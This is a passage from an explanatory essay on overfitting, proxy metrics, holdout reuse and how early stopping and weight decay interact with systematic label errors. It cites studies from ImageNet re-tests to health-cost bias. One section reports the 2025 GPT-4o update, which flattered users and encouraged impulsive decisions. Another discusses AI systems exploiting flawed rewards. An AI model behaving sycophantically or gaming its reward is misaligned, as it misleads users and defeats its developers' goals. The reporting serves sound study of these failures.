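Dwork and colleagues also show how to repair the bound by measuring how much the analyst has learned. If everything the analyst knows about the holdout set fits into *b* bits, that knowledge can lead to at most 2^*b* different models, so the bound holds with *k* = 2^*b*. An exact accuracy on 10,000 examples takes about 13 bits. After ten scores, the margin for the next model is 6.9 points, and after 1,000 it is 68 points, which is too wide to be useful. If the analyst instead learns only whether each of 1,000 models met a target, and only 5 did, there are about 8 × 10¹² possible sequences of answers, and the margin for the next model is 4.1 points.

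Their reusable holdout builds on this idea. The analyst never sees the holdout data and instead submits each model to a program, which compares its training score with its holdout score:

1. If the two scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set.
2. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
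3. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The number of models the program can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them overfit. The program eliminated the overfitting on the random labels. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes really were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The program's answers can be off by as much as the threshold, which was 4 points here. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so it shows that the method can work in practice, but the formal guarantee doesn't apply to it.

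### Re-testing old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for about a decade. If this reuse was as harmful as in the experiment on noise, much of the apparent progress might not have been real. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this with new images collected from the same sources using the same procedures, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

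Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance could explain only about 1 point of this. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost *less*. On ImageNet the results follow a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 70% on the old test images scores about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% on the old images scores about 68.6% on the new ones, so a lead of 10 points grows to about 11. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the later models should have lost their lead on the new ones.

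Recht and colleagues suspect that the new images were slightly harder. Their evidence comes from crowd workers, who had checked whether each candidate image showed the right object. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when the researchers kept the images that the most workers had selected, but 11.8 points lower when they matched the original selection rates. Both sets of images came from the same pool and had correct labels. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same number of points, because the new images weren't a random sample from the original collection.

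Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, randomly splits each test set into a public part, which determines the ranking during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winners. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions. In the competition with the most entries (35,247) among those examined in detail, the public and private accuracies were almost identical.

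Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between the two scores was mostly within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but one had a split that wasn't random, and the other four had very little independent data. For example, one had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 recordings from seven people. The top 10% of entries showed some signs of overfitting, but typically of less than 1 point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

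These results surprised many people, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, also describes them as surprising. Blum and Hardt offer one explanation in *The Ladder* (2015), where they design a leaderboard that reports a new score only when an entry clearly beats the team's previous best. They point out that people who use a holdout set only to check for clear improvements are in effect following the same rule, and so learn little about the data in it.

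Another possibility is that the models people try are much alike. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of overfitting by AI research agents, describes Arora and Zhang's proposal for measuring this. They count the bits needed, as before, to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but nothing that leaked from the test set. A recipe that takes 100 bits to describe has a margin of 6 points on 10,000 examples, however many experiments led to it. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation. These competitions also don't show that reuse is safe when someone deliberately mines the holdout set, as the simulated analyst did.

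### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Selection does more damage when scores are noisy and only the best one becomes public. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the Arena.)

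To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so a difference of this size is unremarkable. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper also simulates the benefit of private testing, but its figures conflict. The summary of results gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the detailed account gives about 50 points from 20.

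When the versions really differ, part of the gain from choosing the best one would persist with new Arena voters. But that version may not be a better model in general. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in training from 0 to 70% while keeping the amount of training fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks benefited little. A new sample of Arena-style questions would still show the improvement.

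### More data for the wrong measure

The bound applies to whatever quantity the validation set measures. For the essay company, that is the grading program's mark, which averaged 85 on fresh questions, while the examiners' marks averaged 70. A larger validation set would only estimate the 85 more precisely.

More data can make the company's choices worse. Suppose it compares this model with a second one that writes shorter essays, which get 84 from the program and 74 from the examiners. The second model is 4 points better by the examiners' marks, but the program scores it 1 point lower. If marks vary between essays with a standard deviation of 10, and each model writes 100 independent essays, the company will pick the worse model about 76% of the time. With 10,000 essays each, it will almost always pick the worse one.

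Whether a check can detect such an error depends on what the check changes. Scoring fresh data with the same proxy reveals only the generalisation gap. All the Kaggle comparisons worked this way.

Scoring a different population with the same proxy shows whether performance depends on peculiarities of the original data, as the new ImageNet images did. It may also expose a flaw in the proxy, but only if the flaw matters less in the new population. For example, the essay company could use questions with a 500-word limit, where the program gives no bonus for length. A sharp fall in marks would suggest that the bonus had inflated the earlier marks, though the shorter essays might actually be worse. If the company instead used another school's questions with no word limit, the program would still reward length.

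Only a different measure of the goal, such as the examiners' grades, can reveal the proxy gap directly, and a few grades are enough to find a large gap. If the difference between the program's mark and the examiners' grade has a standard deviation of 10 points across essays, ten grades are enough to estimate the 15-point gap with a standard error of about 3 points. The second measure helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's errors. If the examiners also liked long essays, their grades would miss part of the gap.

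### Health costs in place of health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that helps American health systems decide which patients should get extra care. Such programs cover about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The program is meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicts how much each patient will cost in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the extra care.

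The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The program predicted cost well. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same predicted risk. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The program didn't use race, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had worse access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates their needs.

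In an experiment on the same records, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way but on different labels. They trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
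| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All these figures come from held-out patients, so the differences come from the choice of label and not from overfitting. A developer who used the holdout set to pick the best predictor of cost would choose the first model, which finds the least illness. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, but it doesn't depend on spending in the same way.

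The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, about 75 times as many, and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. Changing the label to a combination of predicted health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the kind of training or data.

A reply published in Healthcare Finance News called the researchers' conclusions misleading because the cost model is meant to be one of many sources of information, including the doctor's own knowledge of the patient. Doctors had a say in many of the enrolments but corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar risk scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the sickest among them, according to the model trained on chronic conditions, would have given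 26.9%.

### When validation loss is too pessimistic

A validation score can also make a model look worse than it is, the opposite of what happened with the health-care program. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 for 16 passes through about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by contractors.

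In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, validation loss was lowest after one epoch and then rose, which is the standard sign of overfitting. But further epochs improved both reward model scores and human ratings, so early stopping on the loss would have selected a model that people liked less. They instead chose the final version by its reward model scores on validation prompts.

The two measures can disagree because validation loss depends on the probability that the model gives to the contractor's exact words, while judges see only what the model writes. Suppose that at some point in an answer, contractors use one good word 80% of the time and another good word 20% of the time. The model at first gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, leaving 0.3 for bad words. After more training, it gives them 0.9 and 0.01, leaving 0.09. The model now writes a bad word less than a third as often,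 but its loss has risen from 0.87 to 1.01 because the loss heavily penalises nearly ruling out the second good word. This example is constructed, and the real cause may have been different, but it shows that rising validation loss is not enough to conclude that a language model's answers are getting worse.

### A chatbot update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

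The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was the company's own early assessment, and it gives no measurements of how much each change contributed.

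Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general helpfulness. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the group with the new version seemed to like it.

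The A/B test used fresh conversations with the product's users, but it measured their immediate reactions through ratings, preferences and usage, and the new reward was based on much the same kind of reaction. A larger test would probably have confirmed that users liked the update. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

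The one check that relied on a different measure did give a warning. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model for OpenAI reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to its good numbers than to these few vague impressions. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over such impressions even when the A/B results look good.

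## What do early stopping and weight decay do to a systematic error?

Early stopping and weight decay might limit the damage from a flawed proxy, even though a validation set scored by that proxy can't reveal the flaw. They limit how much a model learns from its labels, including the errors in them. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the model learns the flaw before or after the signal, the part of the labels that reflects the true goal. The least-squares model is simple enough to show this exactly.

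### Adding a flaw to the labels

So far, the labels in that model have equalled the true formula plus noise. Suppose instead that the true coefficient in some direction is *b*, but the labels are generated using *b* + *e*, plus noise, where *e* is a systematic error. In the essay example, *b* is what a feature contributes to an essay's quality, and *b* + *e* is what the grading program awards for it.

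Early stopping and an L2 penalty each keep a fraction *g* of the full fit, which is 1 − exp(−*sT*) for early stopping and *s*/(*s* + *a*) for the penalty. The fitted coefficient is therefore *g*(*b* + *e*) on average, and its expected squared error is

(*g*(*b* + *e*) − *b*)² + *g*²*v*/(*ns*)

where *v* is the noise variance of the labels and *n* is the number of examples. The noise term is the same as in the formula that Ali and colleagues give for accurate labels. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, derive the equivalent result for predictions, using least squares with an L2 penalty.

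The noise term vanishes as *n* grows, but the other term doesn't contain *n* at all. It can also be written as

(*ge* − (1 − *g*)*b*)²

Here *ge* is the part of the flaw the model has learned, and (1 − *g*)*b* is the part of the signal it has not yet learned. Longer training increases *g*, so the model learns more of both the flaw and the signal.

### More data, more of the flaw

Suppose the same grading program marks the validation set that the company uses to choose its stopping time. The validation error then measures the distance to *b* + *e* rather than to *b*. With unlimited data, the error in each direction is *s*(1 − *g*)²(*b* + *e*)², plus a constant for the noise in the validation labels. This is smallest at *g* = 1, so the company trains to convergence and gets a coefficient that is wrong by exactly *e*.

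This is an instance of a more general result. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, which is equivalent to least squares when the noise is normally distributed. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that under general conditions the estimate converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, describes this limit as "the best approximation to the truth possible within the assumed model". The "truth" here is whatever process generated the data, so for a company that trains on a grading program's marks, it is the grading program. *maars* (2021) states the least-squares version, in which the coefficients converge to those that best predict the labels supplied.

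A large sample also makes the wrong answer look precise. Suppose the true coefficient is 1 but the labels follow 1.5. With 10,000 examples, a noise variance of 1 and *s* = 1, the standard error is 0.01. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.48 to 1.52, and the true value is 50 standard errors away. White also provides statistics that remain valid when the model is wrong, but they describe uncertainty about the value the estimate converges to, which is still 1.5.

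With limited data, noise can give some accidental protection against a systematic error. Take the two features from before, with *s* = 1 and *s* = 0.01, and a noise variance of 1. The fast feature has a true coefficient of 1, which the labels reflect correctly. The slow feature has a true coefficient of 0, but its coefficient in the labels is 1. With 100 examples, the expected validation error is lowest at about *T* = 69, when the model has learned half of the flaw and the expected squared error of the coefficients is 0.51. With 10,000 examples, it is lowest at about *T* = 460, when the model has learned 99% of the flaw and the squared error is 0.99. The squared error is higher with more data because noise has less effect, so validation error reaches its minimum later, after the model has learned more of the flaw.

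Nguyen and colleagues found a threshold for when more data increases a model's error, assuming that all features vary equally and the penalty is the best one for the training labels. With no data, the model sets every coefficient to zero, so its squared error is the sum of the *b*² values. With unlimited data, its squared error is the sum of the *e*² values. More data therefore reduces the error if the true coefficients are larger overall than the systematic errors, and increases it if they are smaller. The amount of noise doesn't affect this threshold.

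They saw the same pattern when they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a linear formula from examples in its input. When the final question followed a sufficiently different formula from the examples, more examples made the network's answer worse. They also trained simple classifiers on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then scrambled the less variable components of the test images to remove their information about the label. If few components were left intact, classifiers trained on more images did worse.

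### Which does the model learn first?

With unlimited data, the noise disappears and the only remaining sources of error are the flaw and the missing signal. Suppose the fast feature is the clarity of an essay's argument, which varies a lot and matters to the essay's quality. The slow feature is the number of footnotes, which hardly varies and doesn't affect quality, though the grading program rewards it. At *T* = 5 the model has learned 99% of the reward for clarity and 5% of the reward for footnotes, and the squared error of its coefficients is 0.002. At *T* = 500 it has learned nearly all of both and the error is 0.99, so stopping at *T* = 5 removes almost all of the flaw.

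Now suppose the fast feature is length, which doesn't matter, and the slow one is the accuracy of quotations, which does, but the grading program rewards both. At *T* = 5 the model has learned nearly all of the reward for length and only 5% of the reward for accuracy, so its error is 1.89, close to the highest for any stopping time. At *T* = 500 the error is 1.00, the same as with no training. No stopping time gets it below 0.9999.

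Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. The table gives the lowest error over all stopping times when the signal and the flaw both have size 1 and lie in separate directions. In every row, the error is 1 before training and after full training.

| Speed at which the model learns the signal, relative to the flaw | Lowest squared error |
|---|---|
| 100 times as fast | 0.002 |
| 10 times as fast | 0.05 |
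| Twice as fast | 0.29 |
| Equally fast | 0.50 |
| Half as fast | 0.75 |
| A tenth as fast | 0.99 |

So it isn't enough for the model to learn the signal slightly faster than the systematic error. An L2 penalty also separates the two less sharply than early stopping does, although the methods are nearly interchangeable against noise. In the footnote example, the best penalty leaves an error of 0.017, about nine times the error left by stopping at the best time.

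The amount of training data has a similar effect, because a model needs more data to learn from features that hardly vary. When Nguyen and colleagues put a strong flaw in the low-variance features, the prediction error fell and then rose as the amount of data increased. When they put the flaw in the high-variance features, the error rose and then fell.

In the footnote example, the reward for footnotes adds only about 0.01 to the squared prediction error on essays like those in the training set, even after full training. It does serious damage only if the number of footnotes varies more, for example because a writing model learns to add dozens of them for higher marks. Early stopping therefore works best on flaws that do little harm on ordinary data, but these may be the same flaws that a policy later exploits.

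### Learning from a flawed teacher

A network can also learn the signal before the errors without being designed to. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a large "student" network that learns only from the labels of a small "teacher". The teacher has had the best possible training on true labels, so its errors come only from having too few neurons. If the student trains to the end, it reproduces the teacher, including its errors. But those errors lie mostly in directions that the student learns slowly, so for a period it has learned the signal but not yet the errors.

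If the signal has size 1, the student's error at the best stopping time can be roughly the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of around 0.0001, up to a constant factor. Oliveira and Paquette also show that no stopping time can do better than the square. Their formulas rely on an approximation for networks with many inputs, which closely matched their simulations.

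This improvement depends on the teacher being able to represent the whole signal. In one of their examples, the signal is mostly a simple pattern, plus a small, more complex one that the teacher can hardly represent. The teacher's labels then contain almost nothing about the complex pattern, so in the notation above, *e* is close to −*b* and the error is about *b*² whatever the value of *g*. No stopping time improves on the teacher by more than a constant factor.

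In another example, the teacher can represent both patterns, but by the time the student learns the small one, it is already copying the teacher's errors on the large one. The lowest error the student can reach is then about the teacher's error to the power 5/3. For a teacher error of 0.001, that is about 0.00001, whereas the square would be 0.000001. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues show in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that, in a wide class of such models, the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does.

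### Labels that exaggerate the signal

Early stopping and weight decay can also help when the signal and the flaw lie in the same direction, so that the model learns both together. Suppose the true coefficient is 1 but the labels reflect a coefficient of 1.5. The squared error is (1.5*g* − 1)², which is zero at *g* = 2/3. With *s* = 1, the company can reach this value by stopping at about *T* = 1.1 or using a penalty of *a* = 0.5. The error is zero because the third of a point of the flaw that the model has learned cancels the third of a point of the signal that it is missing.

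On a validation set labelled the same way, this perfect model would score worse than the full fit. Ignoring label noise, its validation error would be 0.25 and the full fit's would be zero. Measured against the truth, the full fit has the error of 0.25 and the perfect model has none.

A larger or more sophisticated validation scheme would not help, because the data contain information about *b* + *e* but not about how it divides into *b* and *e*. The company would have the same data if the true coefficient were 1.5 and the labels were accurate, in which case full training would be right. It would also have the same data if the true coefficient were 3 and the labels understated it by half, but then the best *g* would be 2.

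A value of 2 for *g* requires a negative penalty, which rewards large coefficients. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) gives conditions under which a negative penalty is best. In one such case, the true coefficients are twice those behind the training labels, and there are half as many features as training examples. With accurate labels, the best penalty is never negative when there are fewer features than training examples. Patil and colleagues study the best penalty for someone who knows the truth, and they leave open how to choose it from data.

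Exaggerated labels can come from a teacher that has overfitted. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a teacher that fits noisy labels with an L2 penalty, and a student that fits the teacher's labels with its own penalty. The noise in the teacher's training labels is random, but once training ends, whatever noise the teacher has fitted becomes a systematic error in every label it gives the student.

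In a simplified version of Moniri and Hassani's model, the true coefficients have an average square of 1, and the teacher's full fit adds noise with a variance of 0.5 to each. The error is lowest when each fitted coefficient is multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3. A teacher that doesn't shrink its coefficients has an expected squared error of 0.5 per coefficient, and a student that shrinks them to two thirds of their size reduces this to 0.33. But if the teacher has already halved its coefficients, they are too small, and a penalty on the student can only shrink them further. Moniri and Hassani prove that, in their full model too, the student never outperforms a teacher whose own penalty was at or above the best value. If the teacher's penalty was weaker, the student can outperform it, though this requires further conditions when the student has more features than examples.

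Early stopping and weight decay can therefore remove much of a systematic error if the model learns the flaw well after the signal, or if the flaw exaggerates the signal. If the signal and flaw are separate and the model learns them at about the same speed, both methods reduce the error only by also losing some of the signal. In every case, the right strength depends on *b* and *e* separately, so choosing it requires information from outside the proxy. A stopping time is a single number, so a set of true labels far too small for training may be enough to choose it.

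### Is a strong enough penalty always safe?

A very strong penalty does not solve the problem for a company without such information. As *g* approaches zero, the model learns almost none of the flaw, whatever the flaw is, but it also learns almost none of the signal, and its squared error approaches *b*². In the example with exaggerated labels, the untrained model has an error of 1, compared with 0.25 after full training on the flawed labels. An essay grader with every coefficient at zero is useless because it gives all essays the same mark.

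Making the penalty stronger can increase the error. In the example where the program rewards length, the error rises from 1 with no penalty to 1.65 with a penalty of 0.1, because the penalty suppresses the slow signal much more than the fast flaw. A penalty of 10 brings the error back down to about 1.01, but the model then keeps only 0.1% of the signal.

The objection is stronger when the flaw is much larger than the signal. If *e* is ten times *b* and both lie in directions the model learns equally fast, full training leaves an error 100 times that of no training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses an extreme case, in which a highly capable AI system pursues a flawed reward based only on outcomes. The paper compares this system with a policy that contains no information about its environment or its designers' goals, and describes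 that policy's performance as "useless but benign". An untrained robot, for instance, will probably fall over and stay there. Under the paper's conditions, a system that is good enough at maximising the flawed reward does far worse than the uninformed policy, so severely limiting the system's capabilities prevents a catastrophe.

However, Marklund and colleagues also prove that the right amount of constraint both avoids catastrophic outcomes and produces valuable ones. In their example of a coding agent for an electricity grid, the strongest constraint would make the agent do nothing. The grid would then run as well as it does under its present human managers, but the company would get no benefit from having built the agent.

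## Do neural networks learn the intended pattern before the flaw?

Early stopping removes most of a flaw from a least-squares model if the model learns the signal much earlier than the flaw. No short formula gives the order in which a neural network learns patterns, so researchers plant known flaws in training data and watch when the network learns them. Networks generally learn random labelling errors late, but they learn many systematic errors early because these often form a simpler pattern than the intended one.

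### Random wrong labels

By 2017, researchers knew that large networks can memorise random labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied what such networks learn first. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Validation accuracy peaked while accuracy on the training labels was still fairly low, then fell as the networks memorised the random labels.

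Arpit and colleagues also counted the images for which a change too small for a person to notice would alter the network's answer. The count rose sharply as the networks moved from learning real patterns to fitting noise, which suggests that the noise required a more complicated rule.

They also compared several kinds of regularisation by training some networks on CIFAR-10 with its real labels and others with entirely random ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was the most effective. It slowed memorisation of the random labels more than weight decay did, with little loss of accuracy on the real data.

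In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) gave random labels to half of 50,000 MNIST digits. After 200 epochs, a network with 4.8 million parameters reproduced nearly all the labels it was trained on, including the wrong ones, and did poorly on new digits. When they stopped training early, the network gave the *true* digit for close to 100% of the training images, including the mislabelled ones.

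Their proof assumes that the images form tight clusters, each containing images of only one class. Suppose a cluster has 100 nearly identical images, of which 80 have the correct label, +1, and 20 have the wrong label, −1. Early in training, the network gives all 100 nearly the same output, and training on the squared error moves this output towards the average label, 0.6. That is closer to +1 than to −1, so the network classifies every image correctly. To fit the 20 wrong labels, it would have to turn tiny differences between images into large differences in output. Li and colleagues prove that this requires moving the parameters far from their starting values, which takes many more training steps. The true labels therefore correspond to the fast directions in the least-squares model, and the errors to the slow ones.

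The guarantee is much weaker than the experimental result. It holds for up to 25% wrong labels in each cluster when there are two classes labelled −1 and +1, but for less than 3% when there are ten evenly spaced labels.

The proof requires only that the errors be a small enough minority in every cluster, so they need not be random. If 80 of the 100 similar images had the same wrong label, the average would be −0.6, and the network would learn the wrong answer as quickly as it learned the right one before. Random flips rarely give most of a large cluster the wrong label, but a person labelling the images will do so if they always mistake one kind of object for another.

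These results still shape methods for training on noisy labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes a principle behind many of them: if an example's loss stays small during training, its label is probably correct.

### Mistakes by people and search engines

Real labelling errors are seldom random. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) trained networks on CIFAR images that people had labelled. At the same error rate, the networks memorised human mistakes more easily than artificial ones. The paper's explanation is that people tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images, so their mistakes follow visible features that a network can learn.

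Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, studied labelling mistakes from web searches. They searched Google Images for the class names in Mini-ImageNet (100 varied classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Workers checked whether each of 212,588 images matched its label. The researchers then replaced between 0% and 80% of the original training images with wrongly labelled web images. For comparison, they made versions of both datasets by randomly changing the original images' labels.

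The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled validation images when half the training labels were wrong. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The last column shows the most accuracy that early stopping could have gained over training to the end.

| Dataset and type of error | Best accuracy during training | Final accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, random | 80.9% | 50.5% | 30.4 points |
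| Mini-ImageNet, web | 80.3% | 72.9% | 7.4 points |
| Stanford Cars, random | 58.8% | 44.1% | 14.7 points |
| Stanford Cars, web | 78.4% | 76.7% | 1.7 points |

Label errors from the web did less damage than random ones by the end of training, but early stopping repaired much less of that damage. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn the correct patterns first when the errors come from the web. Images mislabelled in this way tend to resemble correctly labelled ones. For example, a search for ladybirds also returns flies, and a Honda Civic looks much like a Honda Accord from the side.

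A small difference between best and final accuracy doesn't prove that the network learned the errors early, though. Learning to call a fly a ladybird may do little harm if the validation images contain no flies. On Stanford Cars, the best accuracy was 12.6 points lower when half the training images were web errors than with clean data. Most of the loss was therefore already there at the best stopping time, and early stopping could not recover that part. Some of it probably came from having only half as many correctly labelled cars to learn from.

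When web errors made up half the training data, tuning the weight decay raised the final accuracy on Stanford Cars from 76.7% to 80.0% but lowered it on Mini-ImageNet from 72.9% to 71.4%.

### Features that are easier to learn than the goal

A network can learn the wrong pattern even if every label is correct. Suppose nearly all the training photos of boats show water, and the photos of other objects don't. A network that detects water will score well on new photos from the same source, but will fail to recognise a boat in a car park. The proxy is accuracy on photos like the training photos, and the true goal is to recognise boats anywhere.

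In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed that the harm from a misleading feature depends on whether it is easier to learn than the intended one. They coloured the MNIST digits so that colour and digit matched in 99% of training images, then tested the networks on images where the two were unrelated. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for one trained on images without the correlation. When colour was the goal and the digit was the misleading feature, the network scored 99.97%, compared with 100% without the correlation.

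They found the same asymmetry in CIFAR-10 images to which they had added distortions such as blur or noise. When the type of distortion matched the object in 99% of training images, accuracy at recognising objects fell from 80.0% to 22.7%, while accuracy at recognising the distortion fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%.

Networks learned the harmful features first. The training loss on images where colour matched the digit dropped quickly to near zero. On the exceptions, the loss rose at first and began to fall only after the loss on the matching images was near zero. Stopping early would therefore have produced a network that relied more heavily on colour than a fully trained one.

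Nam and colleagues used this order of learning to reduce the problem. They trained one network to reinforce whatever it learned early, and trained a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. Each image's weight was the first network's loss divided by the sum of both losses. An image with a loss of 3 on the first network and 1 on the second gets a weight of 0.75, while an image with losses of 0.01 and 1 gets about 0.01. When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, the method raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%.

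This is almost the opposite of the usual advice for noisy labels, which is to trust examples with a small loss. If a dataset has both random label errors and a misleading feature, an image with a large loss may be mislabelled or may be one of the few that reveal the intended pattern, and the loss alone can't distinguish the two.

Longer training doesn't necessarily help the network recover either. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network trained on a task where the correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. The data also contain a simpler feature that correlates with the answer. The paper proves that this feature eventually suppresses the intended one during training. If the correlation is as strong as possible, the network always ends up relying on the simpler feature.

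Early stopping can still preserve an earlier correction to a model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies what happens when researchers remove a misleading feature from a model and then resume training. A short run keeps the model's reliance on the feature low, with slightly higher loss. Training to convergence restores the original reliance. How much a short run helps depends on how strongly the misleading feature correlates with the intended ones. Researchers must also know which feature to remove.

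### The same regularisation under two objectives

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested early stopping and L2 penalties directly on misleading features. They used three datasets, and divided each into groups according to the correct label and the misleading feature:

- **Waterbirds** has 4,795 training images, which the researchers made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, water or land. The smallest of the four groups is waterbirds on land, with 56 images.
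- **CelebA** has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the misleading feature is gender. The smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 images.
- **MultiNLI** has 206,175 pairs of sentences in its training set. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are misleading because they are especially common in contradictions. The smallest of the six groups is implied sentences with such a word, with 1,521 pairs.

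Sagawa and colleagues trained some models to minimise the usual objective, the average loss over all training examples, and others to minimise the loss of whichever group currently had the highest loss. For the second objective, the training program kept a weight for each group, raised the weights of groups with high losses, and multiplied each update by the weight of the example's group.

On Waterbirds, strong regularisation meant either an L2 penalty 10,000 times the standard one or stopping after 1 epoch instead of 300. The table gives accuracy in the worst group:

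| Waterbirds | Average loss: training | Average loss: test | Worst-group loss: training | Worst-group loss: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

When the model was trained on the average loss, early stopping nearly eliminated overfitting in the worst group, reducing the gap between training and test accuracy from 40 points to 0.4. But the group's test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 6.7%, because the model no longer learned to classify the group's training examples.

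A constructed example shows why the objective matters so much. Suppose that after a short training run, a network could classify birds by the background, which is right for 95% of training images, or by the bird itself, which so far is right 85% of the time in every group. Using the background gives higher average accuracy but lower worst-group accuracy, which falls to 0% because every waterbird on land is misclassified.

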